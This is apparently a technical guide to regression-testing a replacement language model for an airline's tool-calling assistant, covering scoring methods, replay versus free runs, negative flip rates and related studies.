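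Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario repeatedly to produce as much drift as possible in one model, GPT-5.2, so the rates don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. Drift fell when they swapped memories between scenarios so that the wording no longer matched the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. This variation matters for a regression test because two models that behave alike with an empty memory could differ once real customers' preferences are in the prompt. The airline should therefore test both models with copies of the same realistic memories.

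### A pinned model that may have changed

Providers often offer dated versions of a model that are supposed to stay fixed, but Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a case in which one apparently changed. The experiment used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to judge another model's answers to tasks. The answering model used various prompting strategies, and the judge's verdicts made some of them more likely in later rounds. A coefficient measured how much practice on text tasks changed the strategies that the answering model ended up using for visual tasks. The coefficient averaged 1.176 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it was zero in all eight repetitions.

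Liu attributes the difference to a silent update. The evidence for that is weak because both sets of requests went through an intermediary service instead of directly to OpenAI. On 27 June, requests through another intermediary showed a strong effect again. The paper lists this rerun as a completed check on the official interface, but elsewhere says that nobody attempted one. The effect would also be exactly zero in every repetition if the verdicts never reached the program that adjusts the strategies. And the experiment measured a judge's preferences, so it wouldn't show that tool selection had changed even if the update was real.

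The precaution is easy enough to take anyway. The airline can alternate between the two models during the same hours, rather than comparing the candidate with the incumbent's scores from months ago.

### Prompts tuned to the incumbent

Identical conditions can still favour the current model. The airline's staff have spent months rewording the prompt whenever the current model made a mistake, but they have not adapted it to the candidate. A token limit that suits the current model may also cut off a candidate that reasons for longer.

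GRASP offers some evidence of how large this advantage can be, because Moll and colleagues also gave models skill libraries that other models had written. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with gpt-oss-120b as the incumbent and GPT-5.4 as the candidate, for task types that appeared in training and for those that did not.

| Model and skill library | Familiar task types | New task types |
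|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b, own library | 88.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.4, library written by gpt-oss-120b | 72.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.4, own library | 85.4 | 80.6 |

The candidate scores lower than the incumbent on both kinds of task when it uses the incumbent's library, but with its own library it nearly matches the incumbent on familiar tasks and scores far higher on new ones. The GPT-5.4 figures come from three training runs each, and their standard deviations on familiar tasks are 10 to 16 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. A model's own library isn't always the best one for it. On familiar tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 71.4% with its own library and 79.7% with the one written by gpt-oss-120b.

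The airline should report both results because they inform different decisions. The result with the unchanged harness shows what would happen if the airline only replaced the model's name in its software. The result with the re-tuned harness shows what the airline could achieve after further work, and a loss that remains after re-tuning is harder to attribute to the prompt.

Re-tuning can also bias the comparison towards the candidate. If engineers adjust its prompt until the regression suite passes, the suite is no longer an independent test. They should tune on separate cases and give the incumbent the same number of tuning attempts, since its prompt might also be improved. Moll and colleagues separate their tasks in a similar way. They improve the library on one set, choose the best version on another and score that version once on a third.

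### Tasks with several steps

Many requests take more than one tool call. To move a customer to an earlier flight, the assistant looks up the booking, searches the fare rules, changes the booking and writes a reply. In a free run, each model handles the whole task itself. If the incumbent starts with the booking and the candidate starts with the fare rules, they make their second decisions with different information, so the tester is no longer comparing two choices in the same situation.

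In replay, the tester gives the candidate the incumbent's logged steps up to some point and compares only the next choice, so both models see the same context. But language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so the log may lead the candidate to act more like the incumbent than it otherwise would.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on tasks that extend over several sessions. In one environment, an agent buys six compatible products on a shared budget, one per session. In another, it adds travellers to an itinerary one at a time, and in a third, it searches documents to answer a series of linked questions. One model handled the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, then another took over with the full history. The researchers compared the second model's results on the remaining sessions with its results when it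 had handled every session itself. They drew three pairs from four models, tested each pair in both directions, and used the same harness throughout.

Models generally did better than they did alone when they took over from a stronger model, and worse when they took over from a weaker one. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-4B gained about 35 percentage points by continuing the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Across pairs and tasks, the change in score correlated at 0.93 with the gap between the two models' scores when each worked alone. Earlier mistakes could explain part of this, since a wrong purchase makes later ones harder. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only runs whose earlier sessions had the same pattern of right and wrong results. The changes were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91.

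Individual habits carried over too. The researchers expressed each shift as

(*v*<sub>mixed</sub> − *v*<sub>own</sub>) / (*v*<sub>other</sub> − *v*<sub>own</sub>),

where *v* is a measure such as the number of words in a search query. The three values come from the model continuing another's history, the same model with its own history, and the other model with its own history. A result of 0 means the model kept its habit, and 1 means it fully adopted the other's. Qwen3.5-27B normally used 8.2 words per product search and Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8. With the smaller model's history, the larger one shifted by 0.85, to about 4.5 words. It also began to leave sessions without buying anything, which rose from 1% to about 14%, close to the smaller model's 17%. Habits passed between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B as well, although these models are closer in ability.

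These results come from one run per condition, and the correlation is somewhat inflated because noise in a model's own score enters both sides of it. The models are also mostly unrelated, whereas an incumbent and its successor may already behave alike in many ways. Even so, the direction of the effect matters for a regression test, because replay pulls the candidate towards the incumbent's behaviour and can therefore hide a real loss as easily as a real gain.

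The pull can occasionally help. On physics problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 44.9% with its own history and 52.7% with the weaker Qwen3.5-4B's history. The share of sessions it failed to finish within the token limit fell from 15.2% to 6.3%, which may explain the gain.

Shortening the log does not fully solve the problem. When Choi and colleagues replaced the history with summaries, fewer habits carried over, and Qwen3.5-27B's average score after taking over from the smaller model rose from 23.7% to 29.9%. But when the smaller model took over from Qwen3.5-27B, summaries lowered its average from 28.6% to 14.7%. Summaries also made both Qwen models search more in the document-search task than either did with its own history.

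*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern within single coding tasks, using about 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A cheaper model started a fix and a stronger one finished it, given either the full log or only the edited files. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

| | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 |
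| Stronger model continues with full log | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Stronger model continues with edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 |

The files were the same in both handovers, so the log itself made the stronger models perform worse. When the stronger model went first, removing its log made the cheaper model perform worse.

Ganz and colleagues scored only tasks in which the switch took place under every method, because a run that ends earlier provides no evidence about the switch. A test that replays up to the tenth step likewise leaves out every task the incumbent finished sooner. Those tasks tend to be easier, so both models need to be scored on the same remaining cases.

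The airline can use replay to compare single decisions and free runs to compare whole tasks. A free run needs a simulated booking system that responds sensibly to calls in any order, and a way to judge different routes to the same result. The tester can also give the incumbent the candidate's logs to see how much replay distorts the comparison. Replay also tests a situation that will occur on the day of the switch, when the candidate takes over conversations that the incumbent began.

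### Running only the cases a change is likely to affect

Free runs, repeated runs and two versions of the harness quickly multiply the amount of testing. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace which tests use the changed code and run only those. Testers can't select tests this way after an update to a model's weights, because the model uses the same weights for many tasks.

CASPER instead runs one to four cases from every slice on the new version and uses the results to decide where to look further. It compares the failure rate and the ten measures of the model's working method with those of the old version. Classifiers trained on earlier changes with known results then estimate whether each slice has regressed, and CASPER ranks the slices by these estimates. With 52 slices, this first pass takes 52 to 208 runs instead of 500.

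Checking slices in the ranked order found regressed ones sooner than checking them in random order for all four changes the researchers tried, two to the model and two to the prompt. But they evaluated the ranking on sets in which half the slices had regressed, whereas only 7 of 52 regressed in the update from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Regressed slices are harder to find when rare. The method also needs a record of earlier changes and their results, which the airline won't have at its first update.

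A ranking like this can help the airline decide where to spend a limited testing budget during development, when engineers change the prompt several times a day. It is a weaker basis for the final decision, because a slice that looked unaffected after two cases may still do worse on the others.

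## Deciding when two different tool calls are the same behaviour

Two models given the same request in the same harness will often write different tool calls. One may list the arguments in a different order, format a date differently, or search the policy before looking up the booking. The scoring rule determines which of these differences count as failures. A rule that is too strict fails calls that do what the airline wants, and one that is too loose passes calls that do something else.

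### The layers of a tool-using answer

A test can score six layers of an answer separately. In this table, a customer asks to move to an earlier flight.

| Layer | A difference that usually matters | A difference that usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Promising the earlier flight without changing the booking | Answering from an earlier search result instead of searching again |
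| Which tool | Issuing a refund instead of changing the booking | Reading the fare conditions in the booking record instead of the policy |
| Order of calls | Changing the booking before checking the fee | Looking up the booking and searching the policy in either order |
| Arguments | 16 June instead of 15 June | "15 June" instead of "15th June" |
| Effect on the booking system | A second booking alongside the first | A different time stamp |
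| Closing text | The wrong fee | Other wording for the right fee |

Which differences between tool calls matter in a test depends on the behaviour the airline wants to protect. An assistant that refunds 204 euros when the airline owes 240 passes a test of tool selection but fails a test of correct refunds. Similarly, the booking record may be as good a source as the policy, unless the airline requires the assistant to check the current policy before promising anything.

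Separate scores also help to locate a fault. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models trained on three different datasets, using 200 cases that each require several calls. One model made the wrong number of calls in 36% of cases, and the other two in 10% and 5.5%. Among outputs with the right number of calls, each model failed to match the reference in about 11%. The difference between the models was therefore almost entirely in how many calls they made, which a single pass rate would not show.

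### Three pairs of calls scored five ways

In the following invented pairs, the incumbent's call is also the label.

- **Reordered refund.** The airline has cancelled a flight, and the customer wants the 240 euros back. The incumbent writes `issue_refund(booking="K7QX2M", amount=240, reason="Flight cancelled")`. The candidate writes `issue_refund(amount=240, reason="flight cancelled", booking="K7QX2M")`.
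- **Short refund.** The request is the same, and the candidate copies the incumbent's call except for `amount=204`.
- **Booking look-up.** A customer asks whether a ticket is refundable. The incumbent calls `search_policy(query="economy refund rules")`. The candidate calls `look_up_booking(booking="K7QX2M")`, which returns a record that includes the fare conditions.

The table gives the candidate's result under five common scoring methods. The last row shows only the likely verdicts, because a judge's verdicts can vary.

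| Scoring method | Reordered refund | Short refund | Booking look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Parsed call with permitted values | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Set of acceptable tools | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the set includes both tools |
| Final state of the booking system | Pass, if the check ignores the wording of the reason | Fail | Pass |
| Model as judge | Pass | Fail, but a judge could overlook the amount | Pass, unless the rubric requires a policy search |

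An exact text comparison fails all three, including the reordered refund, which nobody at the airline would consider a change. Checking only whether the call uses an acceptable tool passes the short refund. That is correct for a test of tool selection, but in a test of refunds it would miss an error that costs the customer 36 euros.

### Matching the text or the parsed call

Exact matching compares the model's output with the reference character by character. A sample record in the UK AI Security Institute's *BFCL* has the reference call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Exact matching would reject the same call with `k` before `n`.

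The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the benchmark on which the theorem prover's tool use collapsed, avoids this problem by parsing each call before comparing it. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that converts the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from the name, type and value of each argument. The checker compares the function name with the reference, then the argument names and types, and then checks that each value is in a list of permitted answers, so argument order and spacing don't matter. According to *LoopTool* (2025), version 3 of the benchmark has 4,951 cases, 3,951 of them with a single turn of conversation.

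The Berkeley checker still marks some correct tool calls as wrong. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) needed reliable scores to build a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to make the right tool call. They ran the Berkeley checker and a revised version on the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat. On 2,351 single-turn cases from the Berkeley leaderboard, the model scored 84.1% with the Berkeley checker and 86.7% with the revised one. Across five datasets with 155,611 cases, it scored 35.1% with the Berkeley checker and 85.8% with the revised one.

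Much of the larger gap comes from data formats that the leaderboard's developers did not have in mind. For example, the Berkeley checker stops with an error when an argument contains a nested object. Other rejections come from ordinary variation that would also occur in an airline's logs. The checker rejected a list of search keywords in a different order, a call that left out the page number when the documented default was the expected value, and "15 June" where the reference had "15th June".

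The revised checker can also be wrong. It can accept two different phrases as equivalent if a small language model rates their similarity at 0.85 or more, so it might accept "refund to voucher" in place of "refund to card". Still, almost all the disagreements were calls that the Berkeley checker rejected and the revised one accepted. There were 79,446 of these, and only 470 in the other direction.

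False alarms distort a comparison of two models most when they affect one model more than the other. Suppose the airline took its labels from the incumbent's logs, where dates appear as "15th June", and the candidate writes "15 June". If 30 of the 600 requests involve a date, the checker could report 30 negative flips even though the candidate chose the right tool and the right day every time. A reviewer should therefore remove the incumbent's stylistic habits from any labels taken from its output.

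A typical error that parsed matching misses is a wrong call that matches a wrong label. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational test cases, they corrected 71 reference answers. They also edited 86 conversations, nearly all because a customer gave a date without a year and the reference assumed one. GPT-5 flagged suspicious labels and a person decided on each, so errors that GPT-5 overlooked probably remain.

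### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A public dispute in 2023 was about whether a change of format counts as a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the researchers gave the models 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and told them to write only code. They then sent each output unchanged to the site's automatic tests. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

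The June version had put its code inside formatting marks that make a chat window display it as code, and Python can't run those marks. Some headline writers still asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. They objected that Chen and colleagues had penalised the June version for the extra text without checking whether the code itself was correct. A later version of the paper includes that check. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

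| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, output as written | 52 | 10 |
| GPT-4, after removing text that isn't code | 52 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5, output as written | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, after removing text that isn't code | 46 | 48 |

After this cleaning, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, up from 26 in March. A company that copied the code out by hand therefore got a better model, while one whose software ran the output directly got a model that almost always failed. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such a change could break products and that their finding was little comfort to the products' users. In a talk that October, they said in summary that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

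Narayanan and Kapoor had a separate objection to a mathematics test on which GPT-4's performance also seemed to collapse. The original test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. When they added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

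But the later version of the paper includes composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored only 50% in March. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, many of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently recognise these easy cases.

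Removing formatting before scoring can hide a real change. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. The March version complied in 99.5% of cases, but the June version complied in only 0.5% because it capitalised the first letter. A scorer that ignores capitals would miss this change, which would break a program that looks for "[yes]".

Repairing the format of a model's output before scoring it can also hide an improvement. The researchers tested GPT-4 in LangChain, a framework for building applications, on questions that required searching Wikipedia. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one case, the March version found the right answer, but LangChain couldn't read it because the output wasn't in the expected format. A scorer that repaired the format first would have credited the March version with answers that LangChain's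 users never received.

The same question arises when a model writes the amount in a tool call as the text "240" instead of the number 240. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes the Berkeley checker as strict about types. *UniACE* (2026) has a language model apply the Berkeley rules, but its instructions allow conversion between text and numbers. If the airline's payment system accepts only numbers, the looser rule would pass a candidate that can't issue refunds.

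The airline can avoid both errors by sending every output through the parser it uses in its product and recording whether the parser accepts the call. It can then clean up the format and score the choice of tool. A call that fails at the parser but passes after cleaning has a formatting fault, which an engineer can probably fix with a few lines of code, though the product is broken until then.

### Accepting more than one tool or route

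When several choices are acceptable, the label can list them all, and the scorer checks whether the model's choice is on the list. This method raises a false alarm when the list omits a valid choice, and it misses wrong arguments unless the test also checks arguments. Staff should complete the list before running the candidate, because if they add choices only after reading the candidate's failures, they score the candidate more leniently than the incumbent.

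For longer tasks, a program can sometimes work out the acceptable sequences of tool calls. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 327 shopping tasks and 1,665 tools. Every tool has declared inputs and outputs. One might take a product name and a store, and return whether the product is in stock. Starting from the information in the request, the program lists every sequence of tools that leads to what the user wants. The benchmark scores the agent's final answer and checks that it comes from a valid tool result, which rules out guessing.

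Two sequences of tool calls that end with the same answer can be treated as the same behaviour if the tools only return information. But they may differ for an airline if one of them changes a booking along the way.

The set can also be empty, when the right choice is to call no tool. *PluginEval* (2026) distinguishes requests where the model must call no tool from requests where it must avoid one particular tool. "Thank you" is of the first kind, while "Is my ticket refundable?" is of the second, because the model may search the policy but must not issue a refund. If the scorer treated the refund question like "Thank you", it would fail a model for searching the policy.

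A model that hardly ever calls anything, like the theorem prover, can get a high score for making no call. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes that a model that doesn't respond at all can too. Failures are easier to interpret. For example, when asked for information about traffic laws in Texas, one of the three models in the training-data comparison called a lawsuit search, a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the question.

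### Comparing the final state

For multi-step tasks, a scorer can ignore the calls and compare the simulated system's final state with the expected state. In the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, the scorer checks the state and the tool results after every turn, and the model must pass every check.

Agarwal and colleagues use a similar rule for single turns. The model may call tools repeatedly, and it passes if the final state is correct and its tool results include all those from the reference calls. A model can therefore make a mistake, read the error message, correct itself and still pass. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of successful turns included at least one failed call. A scorer that compared every call with the reference could have marked many of those turns wrong.

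State comparison has its own false alarms and misses. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 scored runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%), and on 20.0% of those from the Berkeley benchmark. Among 50 multi-turn Berkeley tasks examined more closely, state mismatches accounted for 20 of the 25 official failures. Some were real failures, such as an omitted action, but others came from punctuation or from fields irrelevant to the task.

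On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the experts disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts. Eight were false alarms. In one, a customer was cancelling two flights and wanted to know the cost of the remaining ones. The agent made every expected call, left the database in the right state and correctly gave the total as 708 dollars. It was still marked as failing because the scorer searched the reply for "1628", which included the cancelled flights.

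The other three were misses. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a person without calling the return tool. The expected final state was unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass. The airline would have the same problem with every request for information, because the booking system stays the same whether the assistant searches the policy or invents the refund rules. Final-state scoring should therefore also check that the required look-ups took place.

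Comparing final states also requires a check for unwanted actions along the way. If the assistant cancels the wrong booking and then restores it, the final state may be correct even though the customer has received a cancellation email. *Forethought* (2026), which rescored Berkeley results by hand, accepts different routes to the required state but counts unrequested actions with real side effects as errors, even when the user sees a similar result.

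### A model as judge

Another language model can judge the calls, given the request and a scoring rubric. It can recognise acceptable paraphrases that nobody thought to list. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with a strong model but abandoned it because the judge often passed calls whose argument values were subtly wrong. The refund that was too small because two digits were swapped is an error of this kind.

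Vaghasiya and colleagues found that human experts disagreed most with the judge on LiveMCPBench, rejecting 30.5% of its verdicts. That judge writes new criteria for each task every time the benchmark runs. Across 23 full runs of the same 95 tasks with the same model, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's calls also varied between runs, so the judge doesn't account for the whole range. A frozen regression suite removes one source of variation by keeping the criteria fixed.

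A judge isn't always less accurate. On MCP-Atlas, which also uses a judge, the experts disagreed with 13.5% of verdicts, a smaller share than on the Berkeley benchmark. But the benchmarks have different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank the scoring methods.

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend checking facts with fixed rules and using a judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge can't overturn a failed rule. They built a benchmark on this principle and report that its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, with all 19 disagreements being false alarms. The evidence comes from the benchmark's own developers, and the tasks differ from those in the audit.

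Even with this level of agreement, a comparison of two models can mislead. The experts passed GLM-5 and GPT-4o-mini on 64 of 70 tasks each, but the benchmark passed GLM-5 on 62 and GPT-4o-mini on 58. If GPT-4o-mini were the candidate to replace GLM-5, the benchmark would show a drop of nearly six percentage points, although the experts' pass rate was the same for both. The airline should therefore measure the scorer's errors separately for each model.

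Judges can also favour long or polished answers. Dubois and colleagues (2024) developed a correction for answer length in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark where a model chooses between answers. This matters for updates because length can change sharply between versions. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March 2023 to 4 in June. A judge that prefers long answers could report a regression just because the answers got shorter.

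Blinded judging can reduce this bias. The airline removes the models' names and presents the outputs in random order. If the test concerns the tool call, it also removes the closing text, because a confident reply might convince the judge that the model issued a refund when it didn't. The style of the calls may still reveal which model made them. To measure the remaining bias, the airline can attach a short and a long reply to the same call and count how often the verdict changes. It can also plant known errors, such as swapped digits, and count how many the judge misses.

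### How consistently agents repeat their own calls

The effect of an update is hard to detect in a layer that already varies between runs of the same model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this variation for six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending a message. Each model ran every task 10 times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The temperature was 1, a common default.

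To compare the tools used in two runs, Yagubyan counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The similarity is

1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sequence).

If one run looks up the booking, searches the policy and changes the booking, and another skips the policy search, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency compares the calls at the same step. It is the number of name-value pairs they share divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two calls. The short refund has the same booking and reason as the incumbent's call but a different amount, so the calls share two of four distinct pairs and their consistency is 0.5.

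Average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The closing texts were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the averages to 0.79 for sequences and 0.52 for arguments. Sequence similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may differ.

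Yagubyan also scored whether each run completed its task. When a model's tool sequences for a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, it succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% below that threshold. Argument consistency was not significantly correlated with success (correlation of 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless and that developers should test tool calls instead of text.

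The advice about text is sound, but the evidence that argument differences are harmless is weaker. The scoring rules required certain tools but matched arguments only loosely. For example, a message about a meeting had to mention "3pm" but could otherwise say anything. A missing tool therefore caused a failure, while most argument differences could not. Difficult tasks may also produce both varied tool sequences and failures, without one causing the other.

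The argument measure also gives trivial and serious differences the same score. If the candidate had refunded the correct 240 euros but written "flight cancelled" with a lowercase "f", its consistency with the incumbent's call would also have been 0.5. In a share-trading example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model uses the right tools in the right order but buys 1,500 shares instead of 150.

Yagubyan proposes monitoring only the first two calls, because 60% of first differences occurred there. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two made up most of the run. In a long conversation, a check on the first two calls could miss a wrong refund at the end.

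The study still supports testing tool selection ahead of the other layers, because it was the most stable layer and variation in tool choice was associated with failure. Even so, an average similarity of 0.87 means an agent sometimes picks different tools when it repeats the same task. For arguments, the airline needs a rule for each field. The booking reference, amount and date must be correct, but the wording of the search query and refund reason can vary.

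## Comparing old and new models case by case, with repeated runs

Once the scoring rules are settled, the airline can compare the two models request by request. Researchers first counted negative flips, like the airline's 30, in image classifiers, which give the same answer each time they see the same picture. Language models can give different answers to the same request, as Yagubyan's repeated runs showed, so some of the 30 may be due to chance.

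### Flips between image classifiers

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate, the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Its example is software that sorts a photo collection. An update may reduce the number of mistakes, but each new mistake on a familiar photo still feels like a step backward to the user.

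Two copies of the ResNet-152 classifier, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights, both had an accuracy of 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were images that only the first copy classified correctly, replacing it with the second would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 introduced new errors on about 3% of the images.

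Later studies divide the same losses by other totals, so their rates are hard to compare. The table applies four measures to the airline's test.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Negative flip rate, all cases | 30 / 600 | 5.0% | Share of all requests that the switch breaks |
| Negative flip rate, cases the incumbent got right | 30 / 540 | 5.6% | Share of working requests that the switch breaks |
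| Negative flip impact | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.45 | Share of the candidate's errors that are new |
| Relative negative flip rate | 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.11) | 0.51 | Losses relative to the number expected if the models' errors were unrelated |

The last measure also comes from Yan and colleagues. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the incumbent would be right and the candidate wrong on 9.9% of requests (0.90 × 0.11). That is about 59, roughly twice the airline's actual 30.

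### From classifiers to language models

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues found the same pattern in language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing only the random seed for fine-tuning broke between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases on four tasks, although accuracy moved by less than a percentage point. On the question-pair task, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but broke 2.8% of cases.

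They also generated 500 test cases for each of several features of language. A model tended to pass or fail almost all the cases for a given feature. For example, the old model made no errors when an adjective was replaced with a synonym, but the larger model failed 77% of those cases on average, with wide variation between seeds. An update can therefore break a whole type of request while the overall flip rate stays at a few percent.

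*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) included a task closer to tool selection. A parser had to turn a request to a voice assistant into an intent, such as getting directions, and details such as the destination. Moving to a larger language model raised the share of fully correct outputs from 85.7% to 87.0%, but in 3.3% of cases the new parser was wrong where the old one had been right. The paper also introduced negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that the old model didn't make, which was 0.25 here.

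Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the measure to generative language models in *MUSCLE*. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each task and repeated this training whenever the underlying model changed. The table shows results for four of the updates, in percent, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

| Update and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips, all cases | Flips, cases the old model got right |
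|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 1 to 2, choosing a text's continuation | 72.7 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, choosing a text's continuation | 32.4 | 69.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, school mathematics | 26.7 | 29.9 | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 58.9 |

The Llama update left accuracy almost unchanged but turned a tenth of all cases from right to wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues observe that updates with smaller gains in accuracy tend to produce more flips. In mathematics, this depends on whether flips are counted as a share of all cases or only of those the old model got right. The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 broke only 2% of all cases, but these were more than half of the cases Phi 1 had got right.

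For free text, the researchers scored each output against a reference and counted a flip whenever the new score was lower. When they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score for dialogue summaries rose slightly, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. The score measures overlap in wording, so two equally good models that phrase things differently could also produce that figure. A flip count is more informative when each case has a clear right answer, as tool selection usually does.

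Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both models are wrong in different ways, because users learn to work around a predictable mistake. In the airline's test, both models failed on 36 requests. If the candidate made a different wrong choice from the old model on 12 of them, the rate including these cases would be (30 + 12) / 600, or 7.0%.

They then trained a new adapter to reduce the flips. When the adapter predicted a token wrongly, training pulled its probabilities towards the old model's. Otherwise, training pulled them towards the updated model's. On the first update in the table, flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1%. But accuracy also rose to 79.5%, and a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. The negative flip impact fell less sharply, from 0.38 to 0.30. The method also needs access to the weights, so developers can use it but a customer like the airline cannot.

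### Several measures of the same program

A single score per case can hide that an update reduced one kind of error but increased another. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared models that write Python code. It had each model write ten programs per task and checked them for failed tests, syntax errors, missing imports, readability and speed. The tasks were 164 short algorithmic problems from HumanEval+ and 1,140 problems from BigCodeBench that involve software libraries.

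The table shows the change in the share of programs with each fault, in percentage points. A plus sign means the new model did worse.

| Update and tasks | Failed tests | Syntax errors | Missing imports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin; HumanEval+ | −2.0 | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2; HumanEval+ | +18.7 | +9.0 | −3.5 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2; BigCodeBench | −6.7 | +30.8 | −2.6 |
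| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o; HumanEval+ | −4.2 | +0.1 | +10.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o; BigCodeBench | +12.2 | +2.6 | +51.6 |

Training on Kotlin, a different programming language, slightly improved the model's success on Python tasks, but the model also wrote more invalid Python. The merged model and GPT-4o each did better on one set of tasks and worse on the other, so whether the update looked like an improvement would have depended on the benchmark.

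Moving from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini made programs significantly slower on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks. The paper's summary describes this as "up to 80% performance degradation", which could be misread as the size of the slowdown.

The ten programs per task make the averages steadier. But Abbassi and colleagues average the faults over all tasks before comparing the models, so tasks that improved cancel out tasks that got worse. A gain of 4.2 points could include many tasks that got worse, which anyone with the individual results could count.

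### Predicting which answers will be lost

If the airline could predict which requests an update would break, it could focus its testing on them or keep sending them to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested whether this could be predicted for six updates of open models on six benchmarks, with one run per model at temperature 0. They tried signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer, the difference in the probabilities the two models assign to the same text, and how much the text's internal representation changed.

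They measured each signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that stayed correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 across the five main updates. On harder mathematics and on code, comparing the two models' probabilities added useful information more often than on other tasks. No signal was best for every task or every update.

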